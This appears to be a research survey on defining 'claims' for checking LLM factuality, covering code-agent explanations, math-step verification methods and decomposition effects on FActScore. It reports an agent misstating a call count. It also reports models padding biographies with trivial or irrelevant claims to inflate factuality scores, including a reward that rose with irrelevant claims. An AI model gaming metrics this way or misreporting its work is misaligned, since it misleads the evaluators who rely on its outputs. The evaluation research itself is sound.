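A script gathered evidence by rerunning code, searching files and tracing changes in the project's history. Claude then scored the component and could look for more evidence until it found nothing new. In one error, the agent said that four functions were called "millions of times", although it had counted the calls half a minute earlier and the highest count was 296,681. The agent also misdiagnosed why a user couldn't find a file. It said that the file was in a separate workspace, but every attempt to create the file had failed.

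The categories also help with statements that combine a correct fact and a wrong explanation. In one case, the agent correctly listed nine data fields that had changed but attributed the result in another class to the wrong part of the program. The root-cause category has a separate verdict for a right conclusion with a wrong mechanism, a distinction that a true-or-false label would not show.

### When a proposed fix counts as an error

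Most definitions of a claim exclude advice, but Leith's can include proposed fixes because the project's later history shows what became of them. The verdict on a proposed fix, however, measures whether it succeeded, not whether a statement was true when the agent made it.

The 79.4% accuracy figure counts a proposal as inaccurate if the user did not adopt it. Claude judged 712 proposals and classed 565 as accurate. Of the other 147, users had not adopted 107, and 40 had failed, needed revision or had mixed results. A user may decline a sound proposal because it is risky or not worth the effort, so Leith also reports accuracy without the 107. That figure is 565/605, or 93.4%, which is close to the figure for single facts.

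That alternative has a weakness too, since some of the declined proposals might not have worked. The share of sound proposals would be 79.4% if none of them would have worked and 94.4% if all of them would have. Nobody tried them, so the record cannot narrow this range. It therefore gives little support to the conclusion that agents are much less reliable when they propose fixes than when they report facts.

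The share of responses with an error also depends on whether the definition of a claim includes proposed fixes. Without them, 23.0% of responses contained at least one inaccurate component by Claude's verdicts, and 21.6% by Codex's. With them, both figures rise to 29.5%. These shares may be too low, because the verdicts cover only about 3,900 of the 6,818 components, and errors among the rest would presumably affect more responses.

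A human researcher checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 98.2% of those on single facts and 93.3% of those on proposed fixes, so the judges' mistakes probably matter less than these choices. The larger limitation is that all the responses come from one project, with one code base and one family of models. The error rates may therefore not hold elsewhere, though the categories should be easier to reuse.

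### Claims in a formal vocabulary

Leith's components remain in ordinary language, so a model has to interpret them. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead have a model translate an agent's explanation into logical statements that a program can check. The statements use predicates, which are fixed templates with blanks for variable names and line numbers, and each filled-in template is one claim.

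Their first test concerns uninitialized variables, which a program reads before giving them a value. Suppose an agent explains a crash by saying that `total` has no starting value on line 3 and that line 8 then prints it. The extracted claims would be, in simplified form:

- uninitialized(total, 3)
- flow(total, 3, total, 8)
- use(total, 8)

The middle claim means that whatever `total` contains on line 3 reaches line 8. The explanation passes if its claims satisfy this condition:

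$$\exists x, y, l_x, l_y:\ \text{uninitialized}(x, l_x) \wedge \text{flow}(x, l_x, y, l_y) \wedge \text{use}(y, l_y)$$

The condition holds when some variable *x* has no value at line *l<sub>x</sub>*, its contents reach *y* at line *l<sub>y</sub>*, and the program uses *y* there. A real explanation can span several files, so a model first collects any missing code and writes out the path from the faulty variable to the crash. It then translates that path using a vocabulary of eight predicates. Soufflé, a logic programming tool, checks the condition.

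The notation avoids much of the vagueness of ordinary language. Each claim names its variables and lines, so it has no unclear pronouns. The condition specifies which claims a complete explanation needs, so this method can detect a missing step, which most methods for checking claims can't do. It also reaches the final verdict without using a model.

The main problem is that the extractor leaves claims out. An agent explained 20 bugs five times each, and a human expert judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. After one round of extraction, the tool could verify only 18 of the 88. The missing links were often present in the prose, but the model had not translated them. If it omitted the flow claim in the example above, the tool would return "don't know" even though the explanation was complete. Pooling the claims from five rounds raised the number of verified explanations to 36, with at least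 one for 13 of the 20 bugs. With a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tool verified 27 after a single round.

Sistla and colleagues argue that pooling is safe in practice because the formal check will catch inconsistencies. That seems too optimistic for this condition, which requires only that suitable claims exist. An extra false claim can therefore help an explanation pass but never make it fail. No invalid explanation passed in the experiment, but only 12 of the 100 explanations were invalid.

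Sistla and colleagues check only that the agent's claims entail the condition. A full proof would also show that the code entails those claims, but they leave that step to future work. "Verified" here therefore means only that the explanation is logically complete. An explanation that wrongly said `total` had no starting value would still pass if the rest of its reasoning followed.

### Testing whether two programs are equivalent

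In a second test, the agent had to say whether two versions of a program behave the same way. This test needs a vocabulary of 15 predicates because the claims have to describe every path through both versions. The model that writes the predicates works from the code the agent collected, so the claims describe that code more than they describe the agent's stated reasons.

The agent was wrong about 8 of 20 pairs, and the check caught 6 of these errors. The programs in one pair differed only in how they test whether an object is empty, with one calling `has_value()` and the other `IsEmpty()`. The agent wrongly assumed from common programming conventions that these functions are exact opposites. The check treats functions with different names as different, so it rejected the agent's conclusion.

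That rule also caused the check to reject three of the agent's correct answers. In one pair, the only change was from a `switch` statement to an equivalent series of `if` statements, and the predicates could not express that equivalence. A larger predicate vocabulary might fix this case, but it would also add claims that the extractor could leave out.

The check caught six of the agent's eight errors, but a checker that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six. In those six, the agent had wrongly called two programs equivalent, while in the two that the check missed, the agent had wrongly called them different. The benefit of the predicates is that the check also recognised three of the eight pairs that really were equivalent.

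### Claims written along with the code

Another way to avoid losing claims in translation is to have the model write them in a formal language from the start. In *VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026), a model turns a user's request into a C program and a list of properties the program should have. It then inserts these properties into the code as assertions, conditions that must hold when the program reaches a certain line. For a program that sorts numbers, one assertion is that the list is in ascending order at the end.

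Tools called bounded model checkers then look for any input that would break an assertion. They cover every possible run within a fixed limit, here five passes through each loop, whereas Chern and colleagues use three test inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote 514 assertions across 17 programming tasks, and the tools verified 474 of them without further assumptions. One program accounted for 14 of the 35 that remained unverified, and these failures came from approximations in the tools rather than from bugs.

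A high share of verified assertions doesn't mean that the program is correct, because the model chooses what to assert. In the sorting program, for example, a counter is supposed to equal the number of swaps the program made. But the assertion for this property only compares two variables right after the program has copied one into the other, so it would hold even if the count were wrong. It resembles the trivial claims that SAFE extracted from long answers. The assertion about ascending order is more useful, but a program that replaced every number with zero would also satisfy it.

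The guarantee is also limited to a reduced version of the program, in which a model has lowered the limits in the code so that no loop runs more than five times. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an assertion may hold in this version and fail in the original. They also warn that verified facts about part of a program may lead users to trust all of it.

They tested whether the facts help readers by asking crowdworkers ten multiple-choice questions about the programs. Workers who saw the verified facts as code comments answered more accurately on eight of the ten. However, they had built each question around one of the verified facts, so the comments often came close to giving the answer. The study shows that people read and use such comments, but a fairer test would use questions about behaviour that no assertion describes.

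## What counts as a claim in arithmetic and mathematical reasoning?

A worked solution to a mathematical problem contains calculations, which a computer can check exactly, and reasoning that decides which calculations to do. If only the calculations count as claims, the check is nearly perfect, but it misses the many wrong solutions whose calculations are all correct. Larger claims can include the reasoning, but they are harder to handle because each step of a derivation depends on earlier ones. This dependence matters much less for biographies.

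### One calculation as one claim

The arithmetic prompt by Chern and colleagues extracts each operation between known numbers, along with its stated result. It excludes calculations that contain variables and leaves out units such as dollars. In one of its worked examples, the solution to a problem about a $45 shirt with a 20% discount yields two claims, 0.20 × 45 = 9 and 45 − 9 = 36.

A model (ChatGPT or GPT-4) then turns each claim into a short piece of Python that prints "True" or "False". For example, "30 / 3 = 10" becomes:

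```python
print(round(30/3, 7) == 10)
```

This line divides 30 by 3, rounds the result to seven decimal places and compares it with 10. The model writes the test, and Python runs it. In one solution, ChatGPT multiplied 23 by 4,319,216 and got 99,305,768. The test printed "False" because the correct product is 99,341,968.

The definition doesn't specify how exact a result must be. Another solution gives 60,444,034 / 12 as 5,037,002.83. The quotient is 5,037,002.8333..., so the researchers labelled the claim correct. But GPT-4's test required a difference of less than a billionth, so it printed "False". GPT-4's test for a different calculation allowed a difference of up to 0.01, which would have accepted this answer. The model chooses the tolerance each time, so the same rounding can pass in one solution and fail in another. Even one of the prompt's examples, π × 5² = 78.54, would fail the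 stricter test. Counting a result as correct if it is properly rounded to the digits shown would probably prevent most of these errors.

### Correct calculations, wrong answers

Chern and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school word problems with larger numbers in place of the original ones. ChatGPT wrote solutions to 100 problems, and the extractor found 284 claims in them. Although 246 claims were right, only 47 solutions reached the right answer. The table shows how the check did when GPT-4 wrote the Python tests. The last two counts in each row follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

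| Level | Right | Wrong | F1 | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 246 | 38 | 98.97 | 38 | 5 |
| Responses | 47 | 53 | 80.36 | 33 | 2 |

The check caught every wrong claim but accepted 20 wrong responses. In those 20, every extracted calculation was correct, so the mistake was either in the reasoning or in a calculation that the extractor had missed. The claim-level score doesn't count either kind of mistake because it covers only extracted claims. It is also high by default, since accepting all 284 claims would give an F1 of about 93.

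Running the arithmetic in Python helps. Without it, GPT-4 caught 25 of the 38 wrong claims and 23 of the 53 wrong responses after seeing three worked examples. But a better calculator could not catch 20 of the wrong responses, because the claims extracted from them include no wrong calculation.

### The glasses problem

Chern and colleagues give one of these responses in full. Kylar wants to buy 5,364,765 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that, or $3. He therefore buys 2,682,383 glasses at full price and 2,682,382 at the lower price, which comes to $21,459,061. ChatGPT's answer is $26,823,825. It gets there in three stages:

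1. It calls the number of full-price glasses *x* and correctly works out the total cost as 2*x* + 16,094,295.
2. It sets this total equal to 5,364,765 × 5, the cost if every glass were full price.
3. It solves the equation, finds that *x* is 5,364,765, and puts this back into the formula to get $26,823,825.

The second stage is based on the assumption that there is no discount, so in the third Kylar buys every glass at full price. All the arithmetic is correct, including the multiplication that gives 26,823,825. The definition covers that multiplication but not the mistake, which is to treat the product as the total cost.

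The extractor went beyond the definition on this response. Six of the nine items it returned contained variables, which the prompt forbids. All nine items passed, but including those six didn't help because GPT-4's tests for them checked very little. For "5x", the code compared the text "5x" with itself. For the item that equated 2*x* + 16,094,295 with "total cost", it set *x* to 5, calculated 16,094,305, and compared the result with that same number.

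### Segments of the solution

A definition has to cover reasoning to catch the mistake about the glasses. The prompt by Zhu and colleagues lists inferences as well as calculations. *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the whole response into segments, so the check covers every part.

FELM is a dataset of ChatGPT responses on five kinds of task, with human labels for each segment. For mathematics, ChatGPT split the responses by meaning, and the joined segments had to reproduce the original text exactly. For reasoning problems, which include grade-school word problems, a program split the text into sentences. Chen and colleagues preferred segments to extracted claims because a tool can highlight a segment in the response for the reader.

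For the other tasks, they also tested a method that splits each segment into atomic claims using the *FActScore* approach. They left it out for mathematics and reasoning because the sentences depend so much on each other that short, self-contained claims "cannot be extracted". In the glasses solution, "*x* = 5,364,765" means little without the definition of *x* and the equation it comes from. Restoring that context would mean repeating much of the solution. Their own splitting prompt has a similar problem, because it requires self-contained segments but doesn't allow changes to the text.

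GPT-4, acting as the checker without a calculator, scored an F1 of about 38 on mathematics. On reasoning problems it scored 52, or 64 when it first wrote out its reasoning. F1 here measures how well it found wrong segments, so these scores can't be compared with the 98.97 above, which measures how well a check recognises right claims. Marking every segment as wrong would have scored about 34 on mathematics and 25 on reasoning, so GPT-4 was barely useful on mathematics but clearly useful on reasoning. This was the March 2023 version, and current models are much better at mathematics. The definition still applies, because it gives a wrong decision a place in the text where a checker can mark it.

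### Steps as theorems

A segment in ordinary language needs a model or a person to judge it. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, translate each step of a solution into a theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. (Safe is unrelated to SAFE, the method that checks long answers with Google Search.) It works as follows:

1. A model splits the solution into steps without changing the wording.
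2. GPT-4o decides whether the step needs a check. It may skip simple steps, but not numerical operations.
3. If the step needs a check, GPT-4o writes a theorem. The premises come from the problem and earlier steps, and the conclusion is the new step.
4. An automated prover makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks them.

Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. The theorems can express much more than arithmetic, for example that a certain expression is zero if and only if *x* + 4 = 0.

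A proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but Lean doesn't check whether the premises match the problem. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution says that it originally cost $36. The theorem's premises are that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price, and Lean confirms that the original price is 36. If the solution had misread "60% off" as "60% of the price", the theorem could have used 0.6 instead, and Lean would have confirmed an original price of $24. The second premise depends on how the solution interprets the word problem, and the glasses solution made its mistake in that interpretation.

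Liu and colleagues applied the method to 43,652 steps from solutions by Llama 3.1. GPT-4o translated 71% of them (30,809) into valid Lean, and the prover, a model from 2024, proved 81% of those. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.9% of the translations faithful to the original step. An unproved theorem might be false, badly translated, or too hard for the prover. Newer provers should be able to prove more of the hard theorems, but they can't correct a bad translation.

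The verdict on a single step was weak evidence about the whole solution. Solutions with the right final answer accounted for 56.7% of the proved steps and 40.4% of the unproved ones. Safe therefore uses a small neural network to score each solution from its sequence of states. Safe then combines this score with one from a process reward model, which is trained to rate reasoning steps, and picks the best of five solutions.

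On 500 competition problems, Safe raised Llama 3.1's accuracy to 60.0%, compared with 58.1% for the best reward model alone. Combining that reward model with a second one, without any proofs, reached 59.6%. The gap was larger for DeepSeek-Math, where Safe reached 52.4% and the best combination of two reward models reached 50.1%. The proofs seem to add some information, but much of the gain for Llama 3.1 could come from combining two scores.

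### Why a step cannot be judged alone

Safe uses earlier steps as premises, and those steps may be wrong. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, illustrate the problem with the equation *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, whose solution is *x* = 14. A faulty derivation contains these steps:

1. *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 3/5
2. 5*x* = 9*x* − 20
3. *x* = 5

The first step copies the fraction wrongly. The second makes a new mistake, since the last number should be 21. The third follows correctly from the second but is still false, which You et al. call a propagated error.

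A checker that accepts all earlier steps as premises will approve *x* = 5. A checker that uses only the original problem may instead reject a correct step that depends on intermediate results. You et al. show both failures in artificial puzzles. Each puzzle gives starting facts and rules, such as a rule that derives C6 from SG. In one solution, the model derives SG using a rule that does not exist, then uses a real rule to derive C6. The checker that accepted all earlier steps gave the derivation of C6 full marks. The checker that used only the original facts and rules gave zero to a correct step earlier in the same solution.

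The ARES method evaluates each claim using only the earlier claims it found sound. In ARES, a claim is the assertion of a proposition, and depending on the subject it may be one statement about a denominator, a sentence, or a whole theorem or proof. The facts given in the problem are base claims, which ARES normally treats as true, and the steps of the solution are derived claims.

Soundness is often uncertain, so a model estimates the probability that the available premises entail the next claim. The program then keeps that claim as a premise with the same probability. It repeats the process many times and averages the results. In slightly simplified notation, the score of the *k*-th derived claim is

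$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} \Pr[\alpha]\; E(C_\alpha, c_k)$$

Here α is one selection of earlier claims, *C<sub>α</sub>* is the list of claims in that selection, and *E* is the estimated probability that they entail the claim *c<sub>k</sub>*. Suppose the first derived claim has a probability of 0.8, and the second has a probability of 0.9 if the first is available as a premise and 0.1 if it is not. The second claim's score is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, lower than the 0.9 it would get from a checker that always used the first claim as a premise.

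You et al. prove how many repetitions this needs. For a solution with ten steps, 265 are enough to keep every estimate within 0.1 of the true value of τ with 90% probability. The guarantee covers only sampling error. If the model is wrong about what entails what, τ itself will be wrong, however closely the method estimates it.

With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 90.3% on the puzzles, while a model that judged all the steps at once scored 62.8%. These scores average the F1 for sound steps and the F1 for unsound steps. On PRMBench, a benchmark of mathematical derivations, the two methods scored about the same, at 64.0% and 64.3%. You et al. observe that propagated errors are less common in natural data and that annotators do not always mark them. The puzzles therefore show that a checker can fail when steps depend on earlier ones, but not how often this happens in ordinary solutions. ARES also starts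 from claims that someone has already separated, so it can't find an error in one part of a claim.

### Single operations or whole paragraphs

Another way to deal with propagated errors is to stop at the first mistake. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) orders the parts of a solution by dependency and has a model check them in that order. Checking ends when a part fails, so the model judges each part only after everything it depends on has passed. Each part is a single operation in highly structured solutions and a block, such as a paragraph, in ordinary prose.

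One experiment tested single operations on number triangles. A triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and each new row contains the sums of neighbouring pairs, until one number is left. A triangle that starts with eight numbers requires 28 additions. In about half the triangles, a program changed one digit in one of the sums. The score combines the share of correct triangles that the checker accepts with the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error.

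Qwen2.5-72B scored 98.1 when it checked one addition at a time, but 49.5 when it read the whole solution at once, even with instructions to examine it piece by piece. Both methods scored about 99 on triangles with a single addition, so checking small units helped because the solutions were long, not because the sums were hard. These additions are also claims under Chern and colleagues' definition, and Python could check them without error. Neither Python nor a model checking one addition at a time would detect a number copied wrongly from the row above, because each receives only the addition itself.

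For solutions in ordinary prose, they used ProcessBench, in which people have marked the first wrong step of each solution. Each paragraph was one unit, and the checker was also given the problem and the paragraphs that had already passed. On competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 75.2 this way and 60.7 when it was given the whole solution at once. Checking by paragraph, it found the first error in 64.4% of the faulty solutions, compared with 45.3% for whole solutions, but it accepted slightly fewer of the correct ones.

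Fang and colleagues argue that paragraphs are safer units for prose because a model cannot reliably split loose reasoning into single operations or identify exactly which premises each one needs. PARC, an earlier method that tries to identify the necessary premises for each step, scored 66.5 on the same problems. This result supports giving the checker all the approved text instead of a selection. It is weaker evidence about the best size for a claim, since the methods differ in more than claim size.

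### A few claims that decide the answer

Checking every step also puts effort into steps that hardly matter. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, extract only five claims from each solution. Their method, CLR, prompts the model that solved the problem to list intermediate statements "whose failure would strongly undermine the final answer". The prompt excludes trivial final arithmetic, which Chern and colleagues would include.

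The same model then receives the problem and the five claims, without the solution or the final answer, and tries to refute each claim. It looks for conflicts with the problem or other claims, hidden assumptions, counterexamples and calculation errors. Xu and colleagues expect this to be easier than solving the problem again, because a single flaw is enough to refute a claim, while a solution has to be right throughout. If the model marks a claim "VALID", it has failed to refute the claim but has not proved it.

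CLR uses the verdicts to choose among many solutions to the same problem. A solution's score is the share of its claims that were not refuted, raised to the fifth power. For a solution with five claims, one refuted claim reduces the score from 1 to 0.33, and two reduce it to 0.08. CLR adds up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In one example, five of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer and three on the right one. The wrong answer would win a majority vote, but its solutions contain more refuted claims, so CLR picks the right answer.

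Xu and colleagues compared a vote among 64 solutions with CLR using 32 solutions and 32 checks. On problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, CLR raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-12B from 76.7% to 88.8%, though the model generated a third more text. On the 2025 Carnegie Mellon competition, CLR raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 77.5% to 82.2%, and the model generated 37% less text.

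Results also varied with the number of claims per solution. On the Harvard–MIT problems, GPT-OSS-20B reached 72.5% with one claim, 75.8% with three and 79.6% with five. On the 2026 edition, three claims did slightly better than five. The exponent in the score changes with the number of claims, so the test does not separate the benefit of more claims from the benefit of a harsher penalty.

These figures measure only the final choice of answer, not how often the verdicts on individual claims were right or whether the solver listed the most important claims. The scoring also favours solutions whose claims the program cannot read, because it replaces missing claims with empty ones and counts missing verdicts as not refuted.

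The glasses solution shows the advantage of the wider definitions. For each definition, the table lists the unit that would contain the mistake and what a checker would have to notice. None of these methods guarantees that the checker would notice it.

| Method | Unit that contains the mistake | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chern and colleagues | None | Nothing, since every calculation is correct |
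| FELM | The segment that sets the total equal to 5,364,765 × 5 | A comparison with the discount in the problem |
| Safe | The same step, as a theorem | A failed proof, unless the translation makes the false equation a premise |
| ARES | The proposition that the total is 5,364,765 × 5 | A low probability that the sound premises entail it |
| Graph of Verification | The paragraph with that equation | A check against the problem and the approved paragraphs |
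| CLR | A claim that Kylar pays full price for every glass, if the solver lists it | A conflict with the problem |

### Removing claims without breaking the argument

Some methods use verdicts on claims to edit the response. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove the least certain claims until the rest is likely to be correct. They set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses examples with known answers to limit the error rate on new ones.

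Suppose the goal is for 90% of edited responses to contain no false claims, and there are 99 example questions. For each example, the method splits the response into claims, gives each a confidence score, and records the highest score that any false claim received. It sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the cut-off. Removing every claim that scored at or below the cut-off would have removed all the false claims from at least 90 of the examples. The method then applies the same cut-off to new responses and merges the remaining claims.

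The guarantee holds on average over new questions, as long as they come from the same kind of source as the examples. It holds even when the confidence scores are poor, but the method then removes more of the correct claims. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method raised the share of correct responses from 75% to 95%. Mohri and Hashimoto report that most claims remained across the tasks they tested.

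To avoid judging every possible edited text, the method assumes that a merged text is correct exactly when each of its claims is correct:

$$y^* \Rightarrow M(c_1,\dots,c_n) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y^* \Rightarrow c_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here *y\** is the reference knowledge, *M* merges the claims into one text, and the arrow means "entails". This is reasonable for a biography, because removing a doubtful birthplace doesn't affect the sentence about the person's career.

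The assumption allows gaps in a derivation. A correct solution to the earlier equation goes from *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 to 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 to *x* = 14. If the middle step gets a low score, the method removes it, and the remaining text states the equation and concludes that *x* is 14. Both statements are true, so the response counts as correct, but the reader can no longer see how one leads to the other. In the glasses problem, the method could remove the sentence that defines *x* and keep the equations that use it.

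Later work on "coherent factuality" allows a conclusion to stay only if its premises stay too. In the example, the editor would have to keep the middle step or remove *x* = 14 along with it. This preserves the argument, but removing one doubtful step near the start could also remove most of a correct solution, including the final answer. Someone who wants only the value of *x* may therefore prefer the method by Mohri and Hashimoto, while a student who wants to follow the derivation needs the coherent version. To produce that version, the extractor has to record which earlier claims each claim depends on, but most extraction prompts return flat lists without that information.

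## How much does a factuality score change when the definition changes?

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" to illustrate how extraction can go wrong. The sentence is half right, since Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. The table shows four lists of claims an extractor might return and the factual precision each would produce.

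| Claims about Babbage | True claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Mathematician; philosopher; engineer; dancer; food critic; French | 3 of 6 | 50% |

The one-claim list omits both errors. Each claim in the two-claim list combines a true statement with a false one, so neither true statement counts toward the score. The six-claim list gets the same score as the accurate four-claim list only by coincidence. The extractor invented two occupations, and one happens to be correct because Babbage was also an engineer.

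### The same biographies with seven extractors

To measure the effect on real text, Wanner and colleagues used the biographies that Min and colleagues collected for *FActScore*, 500 from each of 12 models. They kept the texts, the judge and the Wikipedia evidence fixed, and changed only the extraction method. Six of their seven methods prompt GPT-3.5. The seventh uses a program called PredPatt to extract claims as fragments based on a sentence's grammatical structure, and GPT-3.5 then turns the fragments into full sentences.

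They based one of the prompts, which they wrote themselves, on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's theory of logical atomism, in which an atomic fact gives a property of one thing or a relation between things. They combined this with a linguistic approach that treats events as things too, and used the result to split 21 example sentences by hand as finely as they could.

They also introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that the original sentence supports. The judge sees only the sentence, so a false claim counts if the sentence makes it.

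| Extraction method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore, average of 12 models | FActScore, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| *FActScore* prompt with fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3% | 54.9% |
| *FActScore* examples, told to split "as much as possible" | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% | 56.1% |
| Original *FActScore* prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% | 55.9% |
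| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% | 53.3% |
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% | 54.8% |

GPT-4's factuality score for the same text varies by more than 20 points depending on how a claim is defined, and the average score varies by 11. PredPatt causes most of this spread. The source sentence did not support 14% of the claims PredPatt extracted, and some were nonsense. For example, it turned a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree."

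The six prompts differ much less, with averages between 33.0% and 35.3%. The finest prompt lists more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but their averages are the same. Smaller claims therefore don't consistently raise or lower the score. Splitting "French mathematician" separates a true claim from a false one and raises Babbage's score, but splitting a wholly false sentence turns one error into several.

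Wanner and colleagues prefer the method with the highest DecompScore, if its claims also look complete and atomic on inspection. The inspection is necessary because DecompScore only counts claims, so an extractor could raise its score by listing "Babbage was a mathematician" ten times.

### Examples matter more than instructions

The same experiment suggests that a prompt's worked examples affect the claims more than its instructions do. Two prompts had the same examples, but the instructions in one were to list "independent facts" and in the other to split the sentence as much as possible. The stronger wording added only 0.3 claims per biography, and both prompts produced identical lists for the sentence about Nash.

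The Russell-style prompt uses the same example sentences as the original and nearly the same instruction, but it splits those sentences more finely. It produced 10.9 more claims per biography. Reducing the fixed examples from seven to one made little difference, so how the examples split a sentence seems to matter more than how many there are.

The model also copied patterns that no instruction mentions. The *FActScore* examples often repeat a claim with one more detail added, like the tennis claims in the prompt by Chern and colleagues, and so did the claims the model extracted.

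Changing the definition in a prompt but keeping the old examples may therefore produce much the same claims. But this evidence comes from GPT-3.5, and newer models may follow written instructions more closely. The experiment also didn't include a prompt without examples.

Wanner and colleagues recommend dropping every claim that its source sentence does not support, to keep extraction errors out of the score. With the original prompt, this raised the average FActScore from 35.3% to 38.0%. The dropped claims cannot explain the whole increase, because ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% to 59.9% although the filter removed only about 2% of its claims. Some of the increase may come from refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which probably drop out of the average when they lose all their claims.

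The filter also narrowed the gap between the methods' highest and lowest averages only slightly, from 11.2 to 10.4 points. In the Babbage example, it would remove "engineer" and "dancer", but it could not add the claims missing from the one-claim list or split the combined claims in the two-claim list.

### Inflating a score with trivial claims

Some claims follow from the text and are true but uninformative. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and have perfect precision. Their method, Core, runs between the extractor and the checker and keeps only claims that are informative and distinct.

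Core starts with a short list of statements that are true of almost any subject. For biographies, these include that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A model then estimates how likely each extracted claim is, given these statements. The less likely a claim is, the more informative it is and the more weight it gets:

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \left[-\log p(c \mid h)\right]$$

Here *H* is the list of obvious statements and *p*(*c* | *h*) is the estimated probability of claim *c* if statement *h* is true. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6, and a claim with a probability of 1 has a weight of 0. Core drops claims that follow from the list.

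It then chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight, under the condition that no claim in the set entails another:

$$\max_x \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{with} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if } c_i \text{ entails } c_j \text{ or the reverse}$$

*x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if Core keeps claim *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Core can't keep both "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" because the second entails the first, so it keeps the second, which is more informative. Another condition limits the share of claims that their source sentence does not entail.

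The weights also stop a model from raising its score by listing every possibility. Suppose a response states that a coin lands heads and tails. If the extractor splits this into two claims, one must be right, and precision is 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is much less likely than either separate claim, and the score is 0. So Core can change how finely a response is split into claims, as well as remove some claims.

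Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. The table compares these biographies with ordinary ones by Mistral.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
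| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the Core filter, GPT-2 could score higher than an ordinary Mistral biography by writing almost nothing of substance. Adding Core puts every deliberately poor set of biographies below the ordinary one. The filter can also lower the score of ordinary text, as it did on medical questions, where Mistral's score fell from 83.4% to 71.3% with SAFE as the underlying method. Core also needs a suitable list of obvious statements for each subject, written by a person or generated by a language model, and the result depends on the models that judge entailment and probability.

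Padding also occurs in text that wasn't written to cheat. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored models trained with five methods that aim to improve factuality. For each model that wrote at length, between 178 and 223 of its 490 biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. One of the methods, FactGRPO, rewards a model for supported claims, and its reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

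### When splitting makes verdicts more accurate

Another reason to prefer small claims is that they should be easier to check. *CREDENCE* (2026) argues that strong evidence for two parts of a claim can hide a contradiction in another part. Testing this argument requires texts with known verdicts, because a change in the factuality score doesn't show whether the checker was right.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) had a checker judge each text either whole or through its extracted claims, whose scores they combined into one verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models built to compare a claim with evidence.

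| Texts | Checker | Whole text | VeriScore claims | WiCE claims | *FActScore* claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers from FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers from FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak checkers and hurts strong ones. Their results support the harm better than the benefit. On the Wikipedia claims, splitting lowered MiniCheck's score by up to nine points, while it raised AlignScore's by two and left it still close to guessing. GPT-4o-mini is an exception to the pattern, since it did slightly better with VeriScore's claims than with whole answers.

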